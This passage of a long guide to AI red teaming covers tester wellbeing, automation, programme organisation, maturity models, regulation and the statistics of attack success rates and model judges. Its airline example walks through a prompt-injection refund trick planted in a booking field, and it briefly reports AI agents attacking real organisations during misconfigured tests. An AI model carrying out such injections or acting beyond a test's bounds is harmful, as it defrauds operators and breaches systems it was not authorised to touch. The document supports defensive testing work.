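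It also suggests a shared spreadsheet, in which testers record each input, the output and an identifier that helps others reproduce the case. Testers can read one another's entries for ideas and avoid duplicating work, but they may all end up pursuing the first good idea. The airline could have its testers work separately for a day before they compare notes, which would also show how much the findings depend on who was testing. Software can then repeat any recorded attack exactly, but it can't repeat the search that led to it, and another tester might never have asked for a wheelchair.

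### What the work does to testers

Some testers spend their days getting AI models to produce material about suicide, child abuse or racial hatred. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain why this can be harder to bear than content moderation. Moderators review harmful posts that other people have made, while red teamers help to produce the material, often by writing in the voice of an abuser or an extremist. Some red teamers report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and in an earlier study some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

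Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not fully protect testers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker when they communicated with her only through text, but it was still present. Such effects are not universal, since red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

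Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for remedies. Actors use "de-roling", a set of habits that separate them from a character after a performance, and talk with colleagues about how the role felt. A red teamer could use a separate account for attacks and have a similar conversation at the end of a session. Managers could vary assignments so that nobody spends months on one kind of material. Peer support looks promising because, in a study of content moderators, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, whereas use of mental-health services had no significant association with distress. The association with peer support doesn't prove that the conversations helped, and nobody has yet shown that de-roling works for red teamers.

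Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. At another company, men complained about the effects of reviewing AI-generated pornography, and managers gradually gave the work to women.

In support programmes, monitoring testers' wellbeing can turn into workplace surveillance, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out. Consistent support is also hard to provide for testers who work across several organisations or countries.

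Automation could spare people some of this exposure, but Pendse and colleagues warn that the remaining human work may consist of the extreme material that automated methods handle poorly. If managers believe that software does the testing, they may also spend less on support for the people who still do it.

### Dividing the work between people and software

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses "human infrastructure" to mean everyone whose labour goes into red teaming, including employed specialists, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers paid per task, and unpaid volunteers. Zhang and colleagues accept that automation saves time and money, but they want companies to use it to make testers more skilled as well. Newcomers could train on material that gradually becomes more severe, and software could write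 variations on experts' prompts.

They take a similar approach to protecting testers. For example, software could turn a realistic violent image into a drawing, so that the tester sees less detail but still decides whether it breaks the rules. They think standard attacks are useful across many applications, but that each application also needs people who can adapt the tests to its setting.

Their warning comes from content moderation. Social media companies introduced automated filters to process more posts at lower cost, and moderators had to keep up without better support. Wrongly flagged posts added to their workload and drew attention away from the harmful ones. The airline's tester could face a similar problem if a tool produced 500 doubtful "successes" every morning. She would spend her time correcting the judge's mistakes and get little practice at forming her own hypotheses.

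Zhang and colleagues argue from this parallel and do not test any tool on red teamers. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both their paper and Pendse and colleagues' work, so the two are not independent. Still, the risk of losing skills is plausible, and a company can check for it by recording how much time its testers spend reviewing the software's output.

Some testers already divide the work as Zhang and colleagues recommend. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but good examples were scarce. He collected some from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several versions, and the rest of his team adopted the method. The research scientist who starts from an application's purpose uses model-written prompts to cover many topics and human-written ones for subtler and rarer cases.

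Microsoft had a similar division of labour in mind when it released PyRIT. The security professional supplies the first prompts and controls the strategy. PyRIT generates more prompts and points to areas of possible risk, which the professional then explores.

Most of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had not reached this point. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews predate PyRIT 1.0, so some of these complaints may no longer hold. Another interviewee said that in a field with no existing examples, experts have to write the first test cases and principles before anyone can automate the rest. That point is less likely to become outdated.

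At the airline, the former ticket agent would write the schedule-change attack and define success as a refund without a real change to the flight. Software would run the attack several hundred times across fares and languages, and again after every release. She would read the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, where an unexpected question from the assistant might suggest what to try next. The airline should also give her regular time to explore independently of the software's results, because otherwise she will mostly investigate the kinds of failure the software can already find.

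## The case for organisation first: building a programme and judging its maturity

In her report, the former ticket agent asks for one change to the payment software and one to the booking system, but she controls neither. Two other teams probably run those systems and have their own deadlines, and the managers in charge of the assistant may already have promised a launch date. Someone with authority over all of them has to decide whether the assistant can keep issuing refunds until those changes are made.

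People who would build the organisation first think most companies get stuck on organisational problems. A company must know that an application exists before it can test it, and must decide which results are unacceptable before it can judge whether a test has failed. They would therefore settle ownership, scope and decision-making before choosing between human testers and automated tools. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers write security guidance, takes a similar position. It warns that AI red teaming "has limited value" in a company that lacks the foundations of secure software development.

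An obvious objection to putting organisation first is that procedures don't find failures. No inventory or severity scale would have revealed that the assistant saves a wheelchair request word for word, and a company can fill in every form while its testers keep sending the same weak attacks. The dispute is over whether firms are shorter of knowledge about failures or of the ability to act on them. In 2024, experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards after red teaming, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. Ofcom did not count these firms, but a firm that ignores its findings would gain little from having more of them.

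### From an inventory to rules for testers

OWASP now also publishes a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists as an eight-phase method. The first phase, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust, covers planning and scope. A company with several applications has to list them before starting that phase. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), a questionnaire from a security training organisation, checks whether each system on the list has a documented owner, a data classification and an approved use. The airline should also record which model each application runs on, so that it can see at once which applications need new tests when a model is upgraded.

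The airline then ranks its applications by risk. OWASP suggests starting with customer-facing chatbots and with applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. It also says internal applications may be less risky than public ones, which is poor guidance for agents. An agent that only staff can open may still read customers' emails, and a stranger can plant instructions in an email. The airline would do better to ask whose text the application reads and what it can do before a person checks its work.

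For each high-risk application, testers write a threat model, a short account of who might attack the application, how they would do it and what they would gain. In the refund trick, the attacker is a customer with a non-refundable ticket, the route is the special-request field, and the gain is up to $300 a ticket. OWASP divides testing into four layers: the model, the prompts and guardrails around it, the wider system of storage and interfaces, and its behaviour in live use. The refund trick depends on a shared field in the booking system, so a programme that covered only the first two layers would have missed it.

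Rules of engagement set out what the testers may do. OWASP's version covers approved tools, data handling, excluded areas, emergency contacts and ways to restore the system afterwards. *Building an AI Red Team Program*, a chapter in an online practitioners' handbook, gives sample rules. Under these, testers who reach a customer database must prove they have access without copying its contents, and may not try to trick the developers.

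The handbook also rules out attacks that exhaust a system's resources, on the grounds that they cost money and prove nothing new. OWASP disagrees and recommends that testers check rate limits and what happens when an application runs out of tokens. OWASP has the better case, because the airline pays for every token and needs to know whether one customer can run up a large bill. A spending cap on the test copy would limit the cost of testing.

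Testers also need protection, because checking whether a chatbot will write racist abuse could break the company's own conduct rules. The handbook recommends a written exemption for work inside the test environment, but an employer cannot exempt anyone from criminal law. Ofcom points out that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so firms cannot test for it directly.

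### Keeping a test away from real systems

In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The next month, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems.

The airline's tests would be less aggressive but would still combine an attacker model with an agent that can act. If the test copy holds the key to the real payment system, a successful attack pays out real money. The copy should therefore run on a separate network that allows outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses. Its credentials should work only on test systems, and testers should be able to stop every agent at once. Before each run, someone should try a harmless connection to a blocked address and confirm that it fails, because a rule in a configuration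 file may not be in force.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, and OWASP wants test environments to closely resemble live ones. The airline could run most attacks on the isolated copy and then confirm a few findings on the live service, using its own test accounts while the payments team watches. The testers' report should state which version they attacked, as Microsoft advises.

### Tests, severity and the decision to release

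Microsoft advises companies to complete a first round of manual testing before they begin systematic measurement, because it shows them what to measure. After launch, automated tests can run in the build pipeline on every change, while skilled testers return on a schedule and whenever the application gains a new tool. Changes outside the assistant can matter as much. If the booking team adds another field that passengers can edit, strangers have a new way to reach the assistant.

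OWASP offers a general guide to severity with four ratings. The examples and decisions below are illustrative.

| Severity | OWASP's description | Example at the airline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate safety or security risk | A customer can read other customers' card details | Stop the release, or switch the assistant off if it is live |
| High | Significant ethical or operational impact | A customer can obtain improper refunds | Release only with the refund tool disabled |
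| Medium | Notable concern that needs a planned repair | The assistant misstates a baggage fee in one language | Release, with a date for the repair |
| Low | Minor issue to track | The assistant answers in a silly voice when asked | Record it |

Testers should not lower a rating just because an attack often fails. The refund trick worked four times in ten. If the attempts are independent, a customer who tries five times on the same ticket has a 92% chance of at least one refund (1 − 0.6⁵).

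One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that appears only after a long conversation, such as one with more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave that way. This reasoning makes sense for harm that users meet by accident, but not for fraud, because a thief will send 20 messages to get $280.

Every finding needs a named owner who can change the system at fault. The refund trick should be recorded as two findings, one for the payments team and one for the booking team. Otherwise, each team may wait for the other to act.

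The release gate is the rule for whether an application may launch. The airline should write it before anyone sees the results, because managers with a launch date will be tempted to argue a "high" rating down to "medium". The gate might require that no critical findings remain open and that a named executive accept any high ones in writing, with an expiry date. It should also require that the planned tests took place, since a team could otherwise pass by testing less. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of ending a model's rollout if its weaknesses are excessive. It cites OpenAI, which in 2024 restricted Voice Engine, a product that imitates voices, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

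Monitoring continues the search after launch. OWASP recommends logging prompts at every stage and looking for unusual patterns across events that each seem harmless. A single $290 refund is within the airline's rules, but forty in one evening would deserve attention. SANS also checks whether a company can trace an agent's harmful action back to the person who authorised it.

Programmes need to measure their own performance, but some measures can be gamed. OWASP suggests tracking the number of vulnerabilities found, but testers judged on that number could report ten wordings of the refund trick as ten findings. OWASP says the real measure of success is whether an exercise tested the uses and attacks it set out to test.

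### Three applications, three amounts of testing

Suppose the airline has three AI applications. Staff use a drafting aid to write letters, and they read every draft before it goes out. Customers use the support assistant. When flights are disrupted, an internal agent reads messages from passengers and partner hotels and rebooks people by changing their records without waiting for approval. The tester-days below are invented to show how a programme might divide its time and are not a recommended budget.

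| | Drafting aid | Support assistant | Rebooking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text reaches it | Staff, and the writers of any letters they paste in | Anyone with a booking, and partner hotels | Passengers and partner hotels |
| Worst plausible result | Staff miss a false statement in a letter | Improper refunds and leaked bookings | Hundreds of wrong changes before anyone notices |
| Depth | Ordinary use and a general scan of the model | The whole application, including long conversations and planted text | The whole application, each tool's permissions, and chains of actions |
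| Frequency | Before launch and after a change of model | Automated tests on every change, skilled testers each quarter | The same, plus skilled testers before it gets any new tool |
| Mix | Mostly automated | An even split | Mostly skilled people |
| Tester-days before launch (illustrative) | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Tester-days per quarter after launch (illustrative) | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

Over the launch period and the following four quarters, the drafting aid needs 4 tester-days, the assistant 35 and the agent 44, a total of 83. If the airline divided these equally, each application would get about 28 days, which is seven times what the drafting aid needs and over a third less than the agent needs.

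Although customers can't open the agent, it comes first because it receives messages from outsiders and acts without staff approval. The airline could reduce both the risk and the testing by having the agent propose changes for staff to approve. If that halved the agent's testing, it would save 22 tester-days. The testers would then have to check whether staff notice a wrong proposal during a busy evening of cancellations, since approval doesn't reduce the risk if staff accept proposals without checking them.

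Published figures for comparison are scarce, and Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm disclosed the full cost of a red-teaming exercise. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 specialists test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each before its release in 2023, or about 63 to 250 eight-hour days in total. Many other companies would build on that model, so a company testing a few applications of its own should not treat that amount of testing as a target.

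### What the maturity scales measure

A maturity model sorts organisations into levels, from improvised work to routine, measured practice. In *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, the security vendor Cycode counts five independent AI maturity models released between August 2025 and June 2026.

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment, the oldest of the five, covers eight areas of building and running AI, and security testing falls under one of them, verification. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains the scoring. A company reaches a level in a practice only if it can answer yes to every question up to that level, and it gets a plus sign for meeting some of the next level's requirements. It can score itself from interviews and documents, or have assessors look for evidence that the work is being done. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes the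 levels as running from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated processes that the company keeps improving.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) rates a company's whole AI security programme in twelve categories, none of which is red teaming. Level 1 means the company has no AI-specific capabilities. Levels 2 to 4 are called repeatable, defined and capable, and Level 5 is a fully automated programme that improves itself. The Alliance advises most companies not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little. It suggests Level 3 or 4 in most areas for many enterprises, and Level 2 or 3 as a start for smaller ones.

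Only SANS devotes a question to red teaming. The practitioners' handbook has its own maturity scale, but it is one practitioner's scheme and lacks the authority of an official body.

| Step | SANS question on adversarial testing | Practitioners' handbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No testing specific to AI | The company relies on reports from users and paid outside hackers |
| 2 | Ordinary penetration tests include AI systems, but not in depth | An outside firm tests once a year |
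| 3 | Testers imitate basic attacks and compare defences with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI | Automated scans run in the build pipeline |
| 4 | A dedicated programme covers the whole catalogue, with automated tests in the build pipeline | An internal team develops new attacks on the model's parameters |
| 5 | Testing is continuous and detects new techniques automatically | (no fifth level) |

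The two ladders have different requirements. If the airline ran garak every night and employed no skilled testers, it would reach step 3 of 4 in the handbook, but SANS would still expect people to work out which attacks the airline's defences can stop. The airline could never reach the handbook's top step with a rented model, because it can't access the model's parameters. Neither ladder requires an organisation to fix the problems its testers find in order to reach a higher step.

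SANS does try to prevent strong testing from hiding weak management. It groups its 15 questions into three pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI for security work) and Govern (policy and oversight). It then limits the overall stage in two ways:

overall stage ≤ Govern stage + 1

overall stage ≤ lowest pillar stage + 1

With equal weights, a company that scored 5 on two pillars and 2 on Govern would average 4 but be held to Stage 3. The first limit is redundant, because the lowest pillar can never score higher than Govern. Any special importance that SANS gives to governance must therefore come from the weights, which vary by industry. The limits also do little to encourage red teaming. If SANS takes a plain average within each pillar, a company with no adversarial testing could score 4 on the other four Protect questions and still average 3.2 for the pillar.

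OWASP's second scale, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model of June 2026, compares the kind of agent a company runs with how well the company governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes four levels of governance:

- Level 0: the company has not recognised the particular risks of agents.
- Level 1: it runs pilot projects under generic AI policies, with occasional red teaming and no continuous monitoring.
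- Level 2: it has formal policies and a named owner, and people must approve high-impact decisions.
- Level 3: it monitors agents continuously and can pause them with a kill switch.

Infosecurity Magazine lists six kinds of agent and these four levels, while Cycode lists nine kinds and five levels. The magazine's list of agents is probably incomplete, since its summary mentions multi-agent systems, which are not on the list.

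Occasional red teaming gets a company no further than Level 1, which fits the organisation-first view. If governance falls short of what an agent can do, OWASP recommends adding controls designed for agents or cutting the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. Assessing each agent separately is more useful than giving the whole company a single score, because the airline's drafting aid and its rebooking agent need very different oversight and an average would hide the mismatch.

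Most of these scores are based on what companies report about themselves. Cycode argues that a company should claim a level only if a named person can produce the evidence within one business day. Cycode sells software that gathers such evidence, but the rule is sensible and easy to apply. SANS similarly limits undocumented capabilities to Stage 2. If the airline claimed to test the rebooking agent every quarter, for instance, its test lead should be able to produce the last four reports.

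Scores also go out of date. OWASP based its AI Maturity Assessment on an older model, and the team behind that model warns of "maturity inflation" in OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026). A company that uses AI to write ten times as much software may still have its old score even though the same security staff can no longer keep up.

None of these scales comes with evidence that companies at higher levels have fewer failures. The Cloud Security Alliance had specialists choose its indicators and calls its levels qualitative. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, the Alliance calls the first version a starting point and asks users to report what works. The scales from SANS, the Alliance and OWASP's agent project date from May and June 2026, so nobody has had time to score companies and follow them for even a year.

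Researchers could not test a maturity scale fairly just by counting incidents, because a company with good monitoring will record failures that a careless one never notices. A fairer study would give one outside team the same amount of time to attack applications at each of several companies with different maturity scores. Until someone does this, companies can use the scales as lists of work to consider, but a high score is weak evidence that an application is safe.

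### How many companies have a programme

Ofcom wrote in 2024 that every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, and that companies building applications on those models often did their own. Its examples included Snap and Roblox, which have far more engineers than most companies that put a chatbot on a website.

For ordinary companies, vendors' surveys are easier to find than independent ones, but they tend not to measure red-teaming. Cycode, which sells tools for tracking AI use, cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to know where they use AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, 19% claimed complete visibility into how they use AI in software development. These surveys support the advice to begin with an inventory, but they don't show how many companies attack their own applications.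 The 17 interviews by Ren and colleagues don't show this either, because they describe how testers work and weren't a sample of companies. Any claim that most companies now red-team their AI applications therefore needs better evidence.

### What the rules ask

The rules on adversarial testing are strictest for developers of the largest models. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

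Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article doesn't mention red teaming, but a company would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without testing it against them. Cycode's comparison gives August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules, but an amendment has since postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

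The airline's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include fare questions and refunds. A system that ranked applicants for cabin crew would be high-risk. If the airline built that system, the airline would have to meet Article 15. If it bought the system, the supplier would bear most of that duty, and the airline would have to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system in use.

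In the United States, NIST's 2024 generative AI profile is voluntary. It suggests red teaming for problems such as prompt injection, and OWASP quotes its advice that teams should understand both the subject and the social setting in which people will use the system. Contracts can be stricter. According to OWASP, Microsoft requires start-ups to carry out red teaming under its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims.

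A company can be liable even without a rule on AI, as Air Canada was in the Moffatt case. Dated records of tests and decisions could help a company show that it took reasonable care. They could also prove that its managers knew about a fault and launched anyway, so an executive who accepts a high-severity finding should record both the decision and the reasons for it.

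## The case against trusting attack success rates

An executive deciding whether to approve a release will probably ask how often attacks on the assistant succeed. In the earlier example of 12 improper refunds in 400 attempts, the testers would answer "3%". Sceptics think she should give that figure little weight, because testing the same assistant with different attacks, more attempts, another judge or another definition of harm could produce a rate of 1% or 30%. Microsoft's own red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current AI red teaming works.

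### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six early exercises, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers.

The six exercises had little in common. Some tested for threats to national security, others for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept attacking in one area because it was easy to get harmful replies there. A success rate from such a session mostly reflects how easy that area was to attack. All six exercises found problems, but only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. None led a developer to withhold its model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether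 the developer had fixed the problems.

Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had disclosed, so they may have missed private work. Their evidence is also dated, and OpenAI restricted Voice Engine in 2024, which shows that test results can hold a product back. They concede that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they object to treating it as proof of safety. A year later, Majumdar and colleagues still found AI red teaming too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models.

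### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

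One of their examples concerns GCG, the gradient search described earlier. The paper introducing a rival method, Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single reply. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better.

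Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any attack method. They sent 160 published requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used slightly different judges and the model dates from 2023, but any model with random replies can produce this effect. A vendor that advertises a best-of-50 success rate should also report the success rate from repeating the unaltered requests.

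Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The airline would make the same mistake if its refund tests included a customer who was entitled to one.

Attack success rates also depend on how strong the attacks are. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable between defences, because they tested each one on different tasks.

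### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers try again. If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A clean result also proves less than it seems to. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper 95% bound on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, someone who tried 500 times to get a fraudulent refund would almost certainly succeed at least once.

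Ruling out rarer failures takes far larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand to the same standard takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. Comparing two versions is harder still, because testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The airline's 240 Promptfoo tests were too few to detect such an improvement reliably. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but the statistics are standard.

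### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over 200 wordings, one of which always works while the rest never do. A thief who picks one wording at random and sends it 500 times has a 0.5% chance of success, not the 92% the formulas give, but one who tries each wording once is certain to succeed.

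Dependence also weakens clean results. Test collections often contain families of prompts written from one template, and if the assistant resists one member of a family, it will probably resist the others. A standard correction is

effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With 300 prompts in families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the test is worth about 88 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3%. If ρ were 1, the test would be worth only 12 attempts, one per family. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the dependence directly.

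In an adaptive attack, each message depends on the previous reply, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The former ticket agent's day with the assistant was one trial, however many messages she sent. A second trial would need another tester to start without seeing her notes.

Published reports can be unclear about what they count. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can work out the share of prompts that led to a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

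A clean result means little if the attacks could not have found the fault. Kaur therefore recommends running the same attacks on a system known to have the weakness, as a positive control. The airline could put the medical-certificate fault back into a copy of its assistant. If the attacks miss it there, their failure against the repaired version is no evidence that the repair worked.

### How reliably each attack works

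An average success rate over all attacks doesn't show whether the successes came from many weak attacks or a few dependable ones. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured each attack separately. The team, mostly from Fuel iX Applied Research, generated 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a simulated application (19,200 attempts). Every attempt started a new conversation with a new random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. They call an attack's expected success rate over such repeats its discoverability.

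Most attacks had success rates near zero, but a smaller group succeeded much more often. Freenor and colleagues looked for pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different rates and had a language model identify what to imitate in the stronger ones. The resulting instructions improved the attack generator more than instructions based on a single pass or fail for each attack, so the extra measurements contained useful information about what made attacks work.

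The study used one 2024 version of GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, so a blind spot shared by all three could have distorted the results. The term "discoverability" is also misleading, because it measures how often an attack works once someone has it, not how likely anyone is to think of it. The false schedule change in the ticket agent example worked four times in ten, but few customers would know enough about fare rules to try it. The airline should still fix it promptly, because a thief who discovered it could share it.

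### What judge errors do to the rate

Suppose 2% of 1,000 attacks really succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures.

| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are right. It makes a smaller share of mistakes on failures than on successes, but there are 49 times as many failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula, which in plain terms is

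reported rate = share of successes caught × true rate + share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

If engineers halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. An assistant that resisted every attack would still score 5%. Testers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate, but a small error in the judge's assumed false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the judge wrongly counts 4% of failed attacks as successes, instead of 5%, a reported 6.7% implies a true rate of 3.1%. If it wrongly counts 6%, the true rate is 0.8%.

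Repeated attempts make a false alarm on each objective more likely. If testers try each objective 50 times and count it as achieved after a single flag, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses would report success on about 92% of objectives against an assistant that never fails (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the judge's errors are independent.

Even when a judge's overall accuracy is known, the attack success rates it reports can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more successful attacks on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely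 did so with other models.

### How far model judges disagree with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On a set that people had labelled half harmful and half harmless, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The set was unusually hard because a fifth judge had already flagged every reply in it as harmful. The study therefore shows that automated judges are bad at checking one another's positive verdicts, but not that they are near chance on ordinary output, which is mostly easily recognised refusals. In one comparison, the attack that simply generated many variations had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

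Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted an existing definition or left the judge to decide. Wan and colleagues then gave eight judges the same replies from two older Llama models. One reply was an absurd "news" story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

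The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, not a meaningful difference. But two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Main source of error on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Missed fake news and fake reviews |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons |

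The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all the human labels came from one person. Still, a researcher who used only one of these judges could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge's scores gave a rate of 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted 3 or more out of 5 as a success, but 1.3% when they counted only 5.

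A judge can also miss almost all successful attacks. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models accounted for most of the spread. They tended to label a harmful answer as evasive when it appeared in a story or historical account. Without them, the highest figure was about twice the lowest.

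On replies from a second target, one of the small judges labelled none as compliant, whereas the reference judge labelled 128 as compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals. Bin Safi, an independent researcher, had only a small human sample to check against, but it suggested that the small judges were too lenient. This matters to companies that grade replies on their own computers to keep data private. A simple precaution is to print how many replies the judge put in each category. If there are many evasions and no compliance, that is a reason to read some of the evasions.

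Human and model judges can report similar totals without flagging the same replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, but they could have disagreed on as few as 14 replies or as many as 286. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares verdicts reply by reply and finds only moderate correlation between model judges.

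### What a success rate can still show

Most of these objections apply to comparisons between different tests. A company can avoid many of them by sending the same attacks to successive versions of one application, with the same settings, number of attempts and judge. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the reported rate still rises and falls with the true rate, though by less. Large differences also remain when the judge changes. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges gave one attack a far higher success rate than another, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

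If improper refunds rose from 12 to 60 per 400 attempts, the airline would have good reason to stop the release. But a fall from 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance, even if the attempts were independent.

Keeping a test constant takes work. A supplier may update the model behind the judge, so the airline should save its transcripts and have the new judge score the old replies. A new version of the assistant may write in a style that the judge scores incorrectly, so a person should read samples from both versions. If engineers block the saved wordings without fixing the underlying fault, a falling rate shows only that the known attacks have stopped working. None of the studies above followed a company's application through successive releases, so the case for tracking rates over time rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

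Testers don't need a success rate to show that a fault exists. If they get the test copy to pay a refund to a customer with no claim, and can make it happen again, the engineers can start fixing the fault. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. The sceptics' case is therefore strong against using success rates to rank products or certify safety, but much weaker against using attacks to find faults.

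### What a report must state

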